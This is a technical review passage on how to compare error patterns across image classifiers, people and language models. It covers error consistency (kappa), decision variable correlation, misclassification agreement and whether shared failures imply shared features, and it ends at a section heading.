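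Unlike ordinary classifiers, the multimodal language models can give an answer that is not on the list of classes. LLaVA-OneVision did so for 27% of images and Qwen3-VL for 11%. The researchers assigned each of these answers to the class with the closest name, which was correct in 44% and 39% of cases, respectively. A class can therefore be hard for such a model because of its name rather than its appearance. Names can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL3.5 gave an answer outside the list for fewer than 1% of images.

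Agreement can still be high within a narrower set of tasks. In *AnchorScore*, Ma and Zhang (2026) compared CLIP's accuracy on each class with the average accuracy of six multimodal language models. The rank correlation was 0.77 on 13 classes of classroom behaviour and 0.82 on 40 classes of everyday actions. The average correlation among the six language models was 0.86 on the classroom images, but all six came from the Qwen and Gemma families, so they were not very diverse.

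The classroom correlation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.94. The 13 classes also come from three tasks, with eight, three and two possible answers. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time on the first task and 50% on the last, so any two models would tend to score higher on the last, which would raise the correlation between them. On the eight-class task alone, the correlation was 0.60 and not statistically significant. The 40 action classes don't have this problem, but CLIP's accuracy was above 60% on 37 of them, and Ma and Zhang attribute most of the correlation to the few hard ones.

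Other image models agreed little with the language models on the classroom data. The correlation was 0.08 for a ResNet-50 trained on those images, 0.05 for DINOv2 (an earlier version of DINOv3), and 0.20 for SigLIP. The ResNet-50 had very low accuracy on most classes, so their ranking means little. Even two CLIP models with the same architecture but different training images had different correlations, 0.77 and 0.47.

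Training images also affected which classes were hard in an earlier study of self-supervised models, *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021). It compares features from two networks trained with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. One network learned from ImageNet and the other from images of the same kind as the test set. Largely the same classes were hard with both sets of features when the photographs showed scenes, but not when they showed plant and animal species. Some of the difference for species may be noise, because that dataset has only ten validation images per species.

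*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that vision-language models perform much more evenly across classes than supervised ones, although their overall accuracy is lower. It found a similar advantage for self-supervised models. When the real differences between classes are smaller, noise makes up more of a profile, so some of the low correlations between these models and supervised networks could reflect noise rather than real differences in which classes are hard.

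## What class averages hide: agreement on single images and on wrong answers

Suppose a class has 50 test images and two models each misclassify 10 of them. Both models are 80% accurate on the class, so their class profiles have the same entry for it. But the models may have missed the same 10 images or 20 different ones. To find out, a researcher needs each model's answer to each image.

### Error consistency

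The standard measure of this agreement is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020; not the 2025 paper on vision-language models with the same main title). They applied Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories, to whether each answer is right or wrong.

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and independent errors would agree on a share of

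c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the example, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa depends on how many of the missed images coincide:

| Images that both models miss | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

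Kappa cannot reach −1 here, because two models that are each right on 80% of the images must both be right on at least 60% of them. When the accuracies are equal, as here, kappa is also 1 minus the ratio of the dominance probability to its value under independent errors.

With only 50 images, kappa is very noisy. Two models with independent errors would miss none of the same images about 8% of the time, so even a kappa of −0.25 is weak evidence that they fail on different images. Researchers therefore usually pool the images from all classes.

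### How class difficulty leaks into kappa

When kappa is computed over all classes together, it can be positive simply because two models find the same classes hard. Suppose a test set has two classes of equal size, and two models are both 90% accurate on the first and 50% accurate on the second, with independent errors within each class. The models are both right or both wrong on 82% of the images in the first class and 50% in the second, or 66% overall. Each has an overall accuracy of 70%, so c_exp is 0.58 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.42, or 0.19.

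More generally, if the classes are equal in size and errors are independent within each class, then

κ = 2 × (covariance of the two class profiles) / (1 − c_exp)

The covariance is the average product of the two models' deviations from their mean accuracies. For VGG16 and ResNet50 in Bennett and Min's CIFAR-10 table, the formula gives a kappa of 0.02, although their profile similarity is 0.971. Both networks are right on most images of every class, so differences between classes explain very little of the variation from image to image. The true kappa, like the dominance probability, depends on how the errors overlap within classes, and it could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.88.

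Class difficulty inflates kappa more on ImageNet. If two models had the same accuracy on each class, with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 15 points across classes, class difficulty alone would give them a kappa of 0.12. A researcher can remove this effect by calculating the expected agreement separately for each class and averaging the results. In the two-class example, this raises the expected agreement to 0.66, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa falls to zero.

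### Networks and people on altered images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks and people fail on the same images. Both make few errors on ordinary photographs, so most of the evidence came from three kinds of altered image: line drawings, silhouettes, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For each kind, ten people saw every image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". Sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. An answer to a cue conflict image counted as correct if it matched the shape.

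On the cue conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. Another network, CORnet-S, has feedback connections, and its designers modelled it on the primate visual system. Its average kappa with people was 0.066, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

The ordinary networks also agreed closely with one another. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) reports average kappas of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 for them on the three kinds of altered image. Networks from the same family had higher scores on average, but the highest score, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and design. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks use strategies similar to one another's and very different from people's. They also cautioned that consistent errors are necessary for a shared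 strategy but not sufficient.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, challenged both halves of that conclusion. The low scores between networks and people are partly a matter of accuracy. If the accuracies of two observers differ by *d*, then

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

In the accuracies Geirhos and colleagues published, people averaged 78% on the cue conflict images and ResNet-50 got 18%. Such different accuracies limit kappa to about 0.12, and the observed 0.068 is more than half of that. On the line drawings, where people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 got 14%, the limit is about 0.05, so a kappa close to zero is almost unavoidable whatever strategies the network and the people use. The kappa between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S has no such limit, because both were 18% accurate.

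The same problem complicates a result that seems to point the other way. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained to rely on shape had a kappa of 0.195 with people, about three times ResNet-50's. Such a network probably also gets more cue conflict images right, which raises the maximum possible kappa.

### Bias in the decoder

The other half of the criticism is about the high scores between networks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the experiment had 16 categories, so Geirhos and colleagues needed a decoder, a rule for turning a network's outputs into one of the 16 answers. They averaged the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and chose the category with the highest average. Qian and colleagues found that on line drawings this rule made the networks strongly favour certain categories.

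A shared bias inflates kappa, just as shared class difficulty does. In the extreme case, two networks answer "clock" to every image. Both are right on all the clocks and wrong on everything else, so their kappa is 1, although neither uses the image. With a milder bias, both networks have high accuracy on the favoured categories and low accuracy on the rest, as in the two-class example above.

When Qian and colleagues replaced the averaging rule with a classifier trained on each network's internal activity, accuracy rose, the bias shrank and the kappas between networks fell significantly. They then applied trained classifiers to another dataset, with 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories, for which recordings from the visual areas of two monkeys were available. The networks agreed with one another about as much as the monkeys did. The average kappa was 0.23 between networks and 0.22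 between the two monkeys, whose "decisions" the researchers decoded from the recordings.

Their alternative to kappa is decision variable correlation. For a pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, an observer's decision variable is a number that measures how strongly an image looks like one and not the other. The observer chooses "car" if the number is above some threshold. Kappa depends on both the numbers and the thresholds, whereas decision variable correlation uses only the numbers. The calculation has four steps:

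1. Reduce the activity in the network's second-to-last layer, or the monkey's recordings, to 25 dimensions.
2. Find the direction that best separates the two categories, and record each image's position along it.
3. For each category separately, correlate the positions for one observer with those for the other.
4. Correct for noise by splitting the neurons or network units into halves, then average over all categories and pairs.

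Because the correlations are within categories, two observers cannot get a high score merely by finding the same category hard.

The decision variable correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy correlated less with the monkeys. Networks from the same family were more alike than networks from different families. The nine adversarially trained networks correlated with one another at 0.69 on average, and much less with ordinary networks. This is better evidence of a resemblance among adversarially trained networks than the class cosines of Benz and colleagues, because a wide spread between classes can raise those cosines. But several of the nine were trained in similar ways, which may explain part of the resemblance.

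Decision variable correlation requires access to a network's internal activity, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. It also measures what a newly trained linear classifier could read out of that activity, not the network's own answers. Kappa is calculated from those answers, so if two networks both label most line drawings "clock", it correctly reflects that shared behaviour.

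### Trivial and impossible images

These objections are much weaker when networks classify ordinary ImageNet photographs into the 1,000 classes they learned, because their answers need no conversion and the networks can have similar accuracies. Meding and colleagues trained variants of ResNet-18 that differed in one respect at a time, such as the optimiser, the learning rate, the order of the images or the architecture. Accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 71.5%. The kappas with the standard version were around 0.7 in every condition, and changing the architecture made hardly more difference than random variation in the hardware.

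Class difficulty explains little of this agreement. If the standard deviation between classes is 15 points, adjusting for class difficulty would lower a kappa of 0.70 only to about 0.66. Nearly all the agreement is about which images within a class are hard.

To see where the agreement comes from, Meding and colleagues counted how many networks got each of the 50,000 validation images right. They did this for 13 ResNet-18 variants and again for 11 models chosen to be as different as possible. The second group included a vision transformer, CLIP, BagNet-33, a self-supervised network, an adversarially trained one and one with feedback connections.

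| Models | "Trivial" images | "Impossible" images | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-18 variants | 48.2% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| 11 very different models | 46.0% | 11.5% | 42.5% |

For the ResNet-18 variants, an image was trivial if every network got it right and impossible if every network got it wrong. For the 11 very different models, the researchers allowed one exception, so the two rows are not strictly comparable. Both rows are very far from what independent errors would produce. If 13 networks with 69% accuracy erred independently on equally difficult images, they would all be right on only 0.8% of the images and would almost never all miss the same one.

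About 6% of ImageNet validation images have label errors, but the researchers found that these account for only a small part of the impossible images. Volunteers with no machine learning experience could also often tell trivial images from impossible ones. Shown one of each, they picked the one that was easier for a network 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The formula for the leak between classes also applies to single images. Suppose each image has a difficulty that is the same for every model, and models with the same overall accuracy err independently given that difficulty. Kappa then equals the variance of the difficulties divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall accuracy. It is 0 if all the images are equally hard and 1 if every image is either trivial or impossible. A high kappa can therefore come from a test set with few images of middling difficulty.

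Meding and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the trivial and impossible images and recalculating the kappas, which fell sharply and in many cases approached zero. The researchers concluded that the dataset had obscured real differences between the models.

The drop in kappa is weak evidence that the models decide independently, because the filtering itself lowers kappa. They argued that the drop was not automatic, since any two models could still agree on the images that remained. But the filter removes only images on which all or nearly all the models agree, so every pair loses a large amount of agreement and little or no disagreement. For the ResNet-18 variants, the published averages imply that filtering alone reduces a kappa between 0.65 and 0.70 on the full set to between about 0.2 and 0.3 on the remaining 37.5%. The experiment does show that the high kappas depend on the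 images that were removed, but not that the models' decisions are independent.

### The order in which networks learn images

Networks also agree on which images they learn first. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) compared collections of networks, each made up of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. After each pass through the training images, they recorded the share of networks in a collection that classified each image correctly. An image's accessibility score is the average of these shares over all of training, so images that the networks learn early score high.

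On ImageNet, the scores from two collections of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though AlexNet's error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Collections trained on separate parts of a dataset learned the images in a common test set in almost the same order.

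This order depends on the learning method as well as the images. Hacohen and colleagues also trained AdaBoost, an older method that adds up many weak classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of convolutional networks. When AdaBoost worked from the features of a network trained on ImageNet, its accuracy rose considerably but the correlation fell to 0.05. AdaBoost gives extra weight to the examples it has got wrong so far, which may partly explain its different order.

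Not every dataset produces a shared order. The researchers made a dataset of striped patterns in 12 overlapping classes, and networks with the same architecture learned its images in different orders. The shared order also disappeared when they gave real photographs random labels, which the networks could only memorise. Networks therefore seem to agree on which images are easy only when the dataset has some learnable structure and the models learn that structure in a similar way.

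### Comparing wrong answers

Kappa counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one labels a photograph of a bear "cat" and the other labels it "book". Several other measures also take into account which wrong labels the models gave.

Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, worked from the confusion matrix. They turned each model's errors into a list of shares that add up to 1, and compared two such lists, *p* and *q*, by the Jensen–Shannon distance:

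JS(p, q) = √((D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)) / 2)

Here *m* is the average of the two lists, entry by entry, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical lists and 0.83 for lists with no kind of error in common.

The distance has two versions. The class-wise distance compares lists in which each entry is the share of all a model's errors that fall in one true class. If the classes are equal in size, this list is the class profile of error rates, rescaled to add up to 1. The inter-class distance compares lists in which each entry is the share of errors with a particular true class and a particular wrong answer, such as cats labelled as dogs. With sixteen categories, a class-wise list has 16 entries and an inter-class list has 240.

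The invented Model A, which sorted cats, dogs and ships, labelled most of its missed cats as dogs. If it had labelled all its missed cats as ships, the class-wise distance between the original model and this version would be 0, but the inter-class distance would be 0.54.

Tuli and colleagues compared four vision transformers and one residual network with people on cue conflict images. The transformers were closer to people than the residual network was by kappa and by the class-wise distance, which reflects which categories are hard. They were further from people by the inter-class distance, which reflects what objects are mistaken for. Across a range of models, the class-wise distance followed kappa closely, but the inter-class distance did not correlate with it.

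Some of the transformers' greater inter-class distance may be noise. When errors are spread over 240 entries, many entries contain few images or none, and such small counts make two lists look further apart than they are. The effect is larger for models with fewer errors. Models with a smaller class-wise distance from people tended to be more accurate on these images, so the transformers probably had fewer errors. The study's only convolutional model was a residual network, so its result may not hold for other convolutional networks.

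### Misclassification agreement and class-level error similarity

In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) proposed two further measures. Misclassification agreement uses only the images that both models get wrong. It is Cohen's kappa for the wrong labels:

MA = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of these images to which both models give the same wrong label. To find p_e, the agreement expected by chance, one multiplies the two models' shares for each label and adds up the products.

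Suppose two models misclassify the same 40 cat images. Each labels 30 of them "dog" and 10 "fox", and they give the same label to 32. Then the observed agreement p_o is 32/40 = 0.8, the agreement expected by chance p_e is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and the misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47.

Pooling the classes lets differences between them affect misclassification agreement, as it does with kappa. Suppose two models both miss 50 cats and 50 trucks. Each labels a missed cat "dog" with probability 0.8 and "frog" otherwise, and a missed truck "car" with probability 0.8 and "ship" otherwise. Even if the models choose independently, their expected misclassification agreement is about 0.52, because cats look more like dogs and trucks look more like cars. A high score can therefore reflect resemblance between classes as well as similarity between the models.

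Class-level error similarity needs only the two confusion matrices, so a researcher can use it with old published results or with models tested on different images. For each true class, one takes the distribution of wrong answers from each model, after adding 0.5 to every count so that no entry is zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance above, measures how far apart the two distributions are. Then

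CLED = Σ wᵢ × JSDᵢ and CLES = 1 / (1 + CLED)

where JSDᵢ is the divergence for class *i* and wᵢ is the total number of errors that the two models make on it. CLED stands for class-level error distance and CLES for class-level error similarity. Because the weights are raw counts, a test set ten times as large would make the distance roughly ten times as large even if the models' habits were the same. The similarity score is therefore meaningful only for comparisons on test sets of the same size.

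Xu and colleagues compared these measures with kappa on 14 sets of altered images. Many pairs of models had a high kappa but a low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily degraded images that both models usually got wrong. These models failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers. Other pairs had a very low kappa but a fairly high misclassification agreement, typically where accuracy was high and both models were wrong on few images. On a set of difficult natural photographs, misclassification agreement and several comparisons of the networks' internal activity separated Inception from the other convolutional networks. Kappa showed little of this difference.

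### A comparison of people and 31 models

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used these measures to compare people with 31 models: convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models such as CLIP. The images came from 16 categories and had 14 kinds of distortion, including blur, noise and reduced contrast. The strength of a blur can't be compared directly with the strength of noise, so the researchers graded each distortion setting by how much it lowered human accuracy. They sorted the settings into four groups, from nearly undistorted to so distorted that people could only guess, and left the last group out of the comparison with models.

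Each model's score is the average of its kappa and misclassification agreement with people, divided by the same average between people. Vision-language models scored well under both moderate and severe distortion, but no model came close to the agreement between people. Convolutional networks resembled people more than transformers did under moderate distortion, and less under severe distortion. The transformer group also included EfficientNet, a convolutional network, so this comparison is not purely one of architecture.

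The ranking under severe distortion is hard to interpret because half of it is based on kappa. A network whose accuracy collapses while people still recognise many of the images cannot have a high kappa with them. The reversal between convolutional networks and transformers may therefore reflect which models stay accurate as well as which make human-like mistakes.

When the researchers severely reduced the contrast, people agreed strongly about which images they could recognise but hardly at all about the wrong labels. Moderate noise and moderate blur led to similar kappas between people, but misclassification agreement was much higher with noise. The researchers used the class-level distance only to compare human errors across conditions. Error patterns were similar in conditions of similar difficulty, and they depended considerably more on difficulty than on the kind of distortion.

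### Agreement between language models

The same ideas apply to language models that answer multiple-choice questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that each model gives to the options instead of marking its answers right or wrong. For each question, they multiplied the two models' probabilities for every option and added up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked one at random according to its probabilities. The average over all questions replaces c_obs in the formula for kappa. The expected agreement assumes that each model spreads the probability it doesn't give to the correct option evenly over the wrong ones, so the measure counts it as similarity when every model favors the same wrong option. For example, two models that give 60% to the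 correct option and 40% to the same wrong one, on every question with four options, would score 0.18. The researchers grouped 130 language models by accuracy, compared each only with models from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Questions that are hard for everyone do not seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

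## Whether shared failures show shared features

Two networks can fail on the same classes, or even on the same images, for different reasons. There is good evidence that networks with similar features make similar errors. But to infer shared features from errors alone, a researcher needs the converse, that networks with similar errors have similar features, and this is much harder to establish.

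### The argument in steps

The inference from failures to features runs as follows:

1. A network's errors depend on the features it uses.
2. Two networks that use the same features therefore tend to do badly on the same classes.
3. Networks A and B do badly on the same classes.
4. So A and B probably use the same features.

Step 2 assumes that the networks also combine their features in the same way and, for example, are equally likely to answer "dog" when unsure.

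Step 4 is not a logical consequence of the others. Its strength depends on how often networks with different features would do badly on the same classes anyway. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after seeing the profiles = odds before × P(similar profiles | same features) / P(similar profiles | different features)

Suppose two networks are equally likely to have the same features or different ones, and networks with the same features have similar error profiles 95% of the time. If networks with different features have similar profiles only 10% of the time, finding similar profiles raises the probability of shared features from 50% to 90%. If networks with different features have similar profiles 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 54%.

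### Local features and robust features

The best-supported version of the argument is that ordinary networks, like BagNets, mostly add up local evidence. Brendel and Bethge tested this with more than class errors. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both misclassified a photograph labelled "cleaver". BagNet-33 confused it with "granny smith", a green apple, and the patches with the most evidence for the apple showed the edges of cucumber pieces. In a photograph labelled "miniskirt", prominent lettering led to the answer "book jacket".

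Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16 on scrambled images, which kept the local textures of a photograph but not the arrangement of its parts. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many such images very hard to recognize. The scrambling algorithm does not work for ResNet and DenseNet, so this result applies only to VGG-16. They concluded that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a similar strategy "at least in part".

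Benz and colleagues had much less evidence when they suggested that adversarially trained networks "learn similar robust features". They relied on the cosines between the class profiles of five such networks, which were above 0.92, compared with 0.88 for ordinary networks. They did not examine the five networks' features.

### Class overlap as a rival explanation

In the same paper, Benz and colleagues suggest that a class is hard when another class in the dataset closely resembles it. This explanation does not require the networks to share features. In the confusion matrix of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, cats and dogs had the lowest accuracies, and the matrix was highly symmetric, meaning the network mistook one class for another about as often as the reverse. On CIFAR-100, most confusions were within superclasses. The network often confused the five classes of people with one another but almost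 never with reptiles.

Another of their experiments counts against their claim about robust features. They used an ordinary network to generate a training set with mainly non-robust features, and an adversarially trained network to generate one with mainly robust features. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each set. Accuracy differed between classes in both cases, and they concluded that the robustness of the features has little to do with these differences. If that is right, a class profile is weak evidence of which kind of feature a network uses, and similar profiles are poor evidence of similar robust features. The experiment is not conclusive, because the networks that generated the training sets probably had trouble with some classes themselves, and the images may reflect that.

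How much two classes overlap depends partly on which features a network uses, however. If a network confuses two classes that have similar textures but different shapes, this is some evidence that it makes little use of shape. A shared failure is therefore informative about features only if the networks could have avoided it by using other features.

VGG16 could have avoided most of its errors on CIFAR-10. *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications* cites an accuracy of 98.5% for PyramidNet, a network trained without extra data. That is about 150 errors on the 10,000 test images, while Bennett and Min's VGG16 made 643. PyramidNet must therefore have classified correctly at least about 490 of the images that VGG16 missed. This suggests that a method can confuse cats and dogs less often than VGG16 did, even though they look alike in these photographs.

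Overlap between classes can still explain which ones lose accuracy. A network that cannot separate every class will probably lose the most accuracy on those that are most alike, whichever features it uses.

### Label faults and kinds of error on ImageNet

Some shared failures on ImageNet come from the labels. The class "tusker" means an animal with tusks, so it includes African elephants, which have their own class. If two networks both answer "tusker" for 10 of the 50 validation images of African elephants, both lose 20 percentage points of accuracy on that class, even though "tusker" correctly describes the animals.

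Peychev, Müller and colleagues, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, measured how common such problems are across 962 models. Their program first sets aside answers that are correct under overlapping class definitions, and then answers that name something else in the picture, such as "barn" for a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn. Missing labels of this kind accounted for up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. The program then sorts the remaining errors by type:

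- **Fine-grained errors** confuse classes that an untrained person could reasonably mix up, such as a cornet and a French horn. The researchers defined 161 groups of similar classes for this purpose.
- **Out-of-vocabulary errors** occur when the picture shows something that has no ImageNet class, and the model gives the name of a similar thing that does.
- **Non-prototypical errors** involve unusual examples of a class.
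- **Spurious correlations** are answers that often go with something in the picture, such as "ski" for a person in a ski mask with no skis in view.
- **Model failures** are errors that fit none of these types.

The mix of error types depended strongly on a model's accuracy and much less on its architecture. It also differed between organisms (410 of the classes) and artifacts (522). Fine-grained errors accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on organisms and up to 50% on artifacts. Spurious correlations were much more common for artifacts, where they explained up to 15% of the best models' errors.

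Shared failures on organisms are weaker evidence of shared features because class overlap can explain many of them. A researcher could calculate profile similarity separately for organisms and artifacts. If it stayed high among artifacts, class overlap would explain less of the similarity, but the researcher would still need to check for label faults.

The error types do not identify which features caused an error. A network might confuse two kinds of fish because people hold both up for the camera, but the program would count this as a fine-grained error because the two classes are similar. When several types fit, the program assigns the least severe. Human experts had attributed 52 errors of one large vision transformer to spurious correlations, and the program classified only 7 of them that way. Shared reliance on backgrounds may therefore be more common than the program's counts suggest.

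Label faults can also lead networks to learn the same features. Peychev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that accurate models use biases in the labels to choose between equally correct answers. If two networks have learned which of two objects the annotators tended to name, they share a feature that reflects the annotators' habits as well as the objects.

### Confusions that come from the background

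Bennett and Min tried to separate errors caused by class overlap from errors caused by irrelevant parts of the picture. For each of their six CIFAR-10 networks, they calculated what share of a class's errors went to each wrong answer, and drew an arrow between two classes when the share was at least 30%. In all six networks, arrows ran both ways between cats and dogs and between cars and trucks, which Bennett and Min attributed to similar shapes. Other confusions ran mainly one way, such as frogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as planes, and they attributed these to the background.

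If this division were reliable, confusions caused by overlap would appear in every network, and we would learn little from them. Confusions caused by the background would vary, and we could use them to identify which networks rely on it. Bennett and Min do describe the background confusions as inconsistent across networks. But the arrow from frogs to cats, which they attribute to the background, appears in all six networks, just as the confusion between cats and dogs does. Ships and planes fit their account better, since that confusion was roughly symmetric in three networks and lopsided in the other three.

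Their statistics did not distinguish the two causes either. For each misclassified image, they divided the network's score for the correct class by its score for the wrong answer. The ratios had similar distributions for both kinds of confusion, and t-tests showed no significant difference.

They also tried removing the supposed cause from two photographs of ships that VGG16 had labelled as planes. For each, they made a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel affects the model's answer, and selected the top 5% of pixels. They then blacked out boxes around these pixels, except on the ship itself. VGG16 classified both altered photographs correctly.

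This shows that the background contributed to these two errors, but not how often that happens or whether the other networks would respond the same way. There was no comparison with boxes placed at random on the background, which might also sometimes correct an error.

### Noise and the claim about robust features

Even if class profiles were a good guide to features, the difference between 0.88 and 0.92 would be weak evidence that adversarially trained networks are more alike. Part of the gap could come from noise, which lowers the scores less when accuracy varies more between classes, as it usually does after adversarial training. Suppose that the true similarity is 0.92 for both kinds of network, that mean accuracy is 75%, and that the networks' noise has a correlation of 0.6 because they share the same 50 test images per class. The expected scores are then:

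| Standard deviation between classes | Expected profile similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.84 |
| 15 points | 0.88 |
| 20 points | 0.90 |

If the standard deviation were 15 points for ordinary networks and 20 for adversarially trained ones, noise would account for nearly half of the observed difference. If it were 10 points for ordinary networks and still 20 for adversarially trained ones, noise alone would produce a larger difference than the one observed.

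Adversarially trained networks may still resemble one another, since Qian and colleagues found support for this within categories, but the per-class error profiles add little evidence for it.

### Masking what another network relies on

A more direct test is to find the parts of an image that matter to one network, hide them, and see how another network's output changes. BagNets suit this test because each patch's contribution to the answer is known exactly. Brendel and Bethge used BagNet heatmaps to choose the 100 most important 8-by-8-pixel patches in each image, about 13% of its area. They masked these patches and measured how much probability other networks still gave to the class they had ranked first before masking.

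For comparison, they chose patches with four attribution methods, which estimate the importance of each pixel from inside the tested network itself. The best of the four was DeepLIFT. The average remaining probabilities were:

| Tested network | DeepLIFT | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16.2% | 15.1% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.9% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
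| DenseNet-169 | 42.3% | 32.6% | 35.9% |

A lower figure means the masked patches mattered more. The patches chosen from BagNet heatmaps mattered more than those chosen with DeepLIFT in every case except BagNet-33 on VGG-16, even though a BagNet has no information about the tested network.

Class overlap cannot easily explain this result, because the test concerns which parts of a single image matter. But two networks can rely on the same part of an image and detect different things there. Masking a dog's head, for example, hides its texture, outline and eyes together. BagNet heatmaps might also do well simply because they cover the object accurately. Masking a randomly chosen, equally large part of the object would test that.

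Brendel and Bethge also tested whether networks add up evidence from separate parts of the image, as BagNets do. Let ℓ(x) be a network's logit for a class on image *x*, and let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be changes to parts of the image that are far enough apart. For a BagNet,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁ + δ₂ + …) = [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁)] + [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₂)] + …

so masking several patches together has the same effect as adding up the effects of masking each one. They masked about a quarter of each image and correlated the two sides of this equation. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks did so less.

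The networks therefore combined evidence differently, but Brendel and Bethge judged their class errors to be fairly consistent. One cannot tell from such similar errors whether a network comes close to just adding up local evidence or relies more on how the parts fit together.

### Changing the training data

Another approach is to keep the architecture fixed and change the training images to make a particular feature more or less useful. If a class is hard because it overlaps with other classes in the test images, it should stay hard. If the feature is responsible, accuracy on the affected classes should change.

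Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, planted a feature by adding a small pink square to some of the North American bird photographs they used to train two ResNet-18 networks. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of the common eider, a sea duck, so it was a useful clue to the species. For the other, it appeared on half of all photographs regardless of species, so it was useless as a clue.

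Both networks reached an accuracy of about 34%. To compare their features, the researchers cut images into patches and recorded the activity each patch produced in a network. They broke this activity into ten "concepts", each of which responds to patches that produce similar activity. They then tried to predict the strength of one network's concepts from the other's activity. One concept in the first network responded to the pink square, and its predicted strength had a correlation of about zero with its true strength. The researchers found high similarity for two other concepts they examined.

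Two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can differ in a feature that one of them uses. The researchers did not publish class profiles, but a feature that helps identify a single species could directly improve only a few of a profile's hundreds of entries, so the cosine between the two networks' profiles would probably hardly change.

Changes in training can also alter a profile, even when the images stay the same. When Benz and colleagues weighted errors on cats 50 times as heavily as usual during CIFAR-10 training, accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 93.1% and overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 80.2%. The network's features may have changed too, but much of this effect could come from the network answering "cat" more often. A difference between profiles is therefore no more conclusive about features than a similarity.

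### Removing the effect of class overlap

With a measure of how much each class overlaps with others, a researcher can calculate how similar two profiles are once its effect is removed. If the profiles correlate with each other at r_AB and with the overlap measure *Z* at r_AZ and r_BZ, the partial correlation is

r_AB·Z = (r_AB − r_AZ × r_BZ) / √((1 − r_AZ²)(1 − r_BZ²))

Suppose two networks have a profile similarity of 0.90. If each profile correlates with class overlap at 0.85, the partial correlation is 0.64, so overlap doesn't fully explain the similarity. If each profile correlates with overlap at 0.95, the partial correlation is about zero.

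It is hard to measure the overlap between classes without using the features under investigation. Benz and colleagues suggested comparing the average logits of two classes, but this measures how similarly a particular network responds to them. Human confusion rates would be a more independent measure. If the measure is noisy, though, it will remove too little of the effect of overlap, and the remaining correlation will look like evidence of shared features.

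Bennett and Min's error rates are enough for a rough version of the calculation. For VGG16 and ResNet50, the average error rate of the other four networks on each class can serve as an estimate of that class's difficulty. Removing the effect of difficulty lowers the two networks' profile similarity only from 0.97 to 0.93, so they have something in common that the other four do not share to the same extent.

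The remaining agreement between VGG16 and ResNet50 need not come from shared features. Cats and dogs account for more than four fifths of it, because both networks miss more cats and fewer dogs than expected from the other four networks. A shared bias toward the label "dog" would have the same effect. Without those two classes, the partial correlation is 0.67, which is not statistically significant with only eight classes (p ≈ 0.10). VGG16 and ResNet50 were also the most similar of the 15 pairs before this adjustment, so they are a favourable case. The calculation also hides features that all six networks share, because it removes the average of the other four, which includes the effect of those features.

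### Links between measured features and errors

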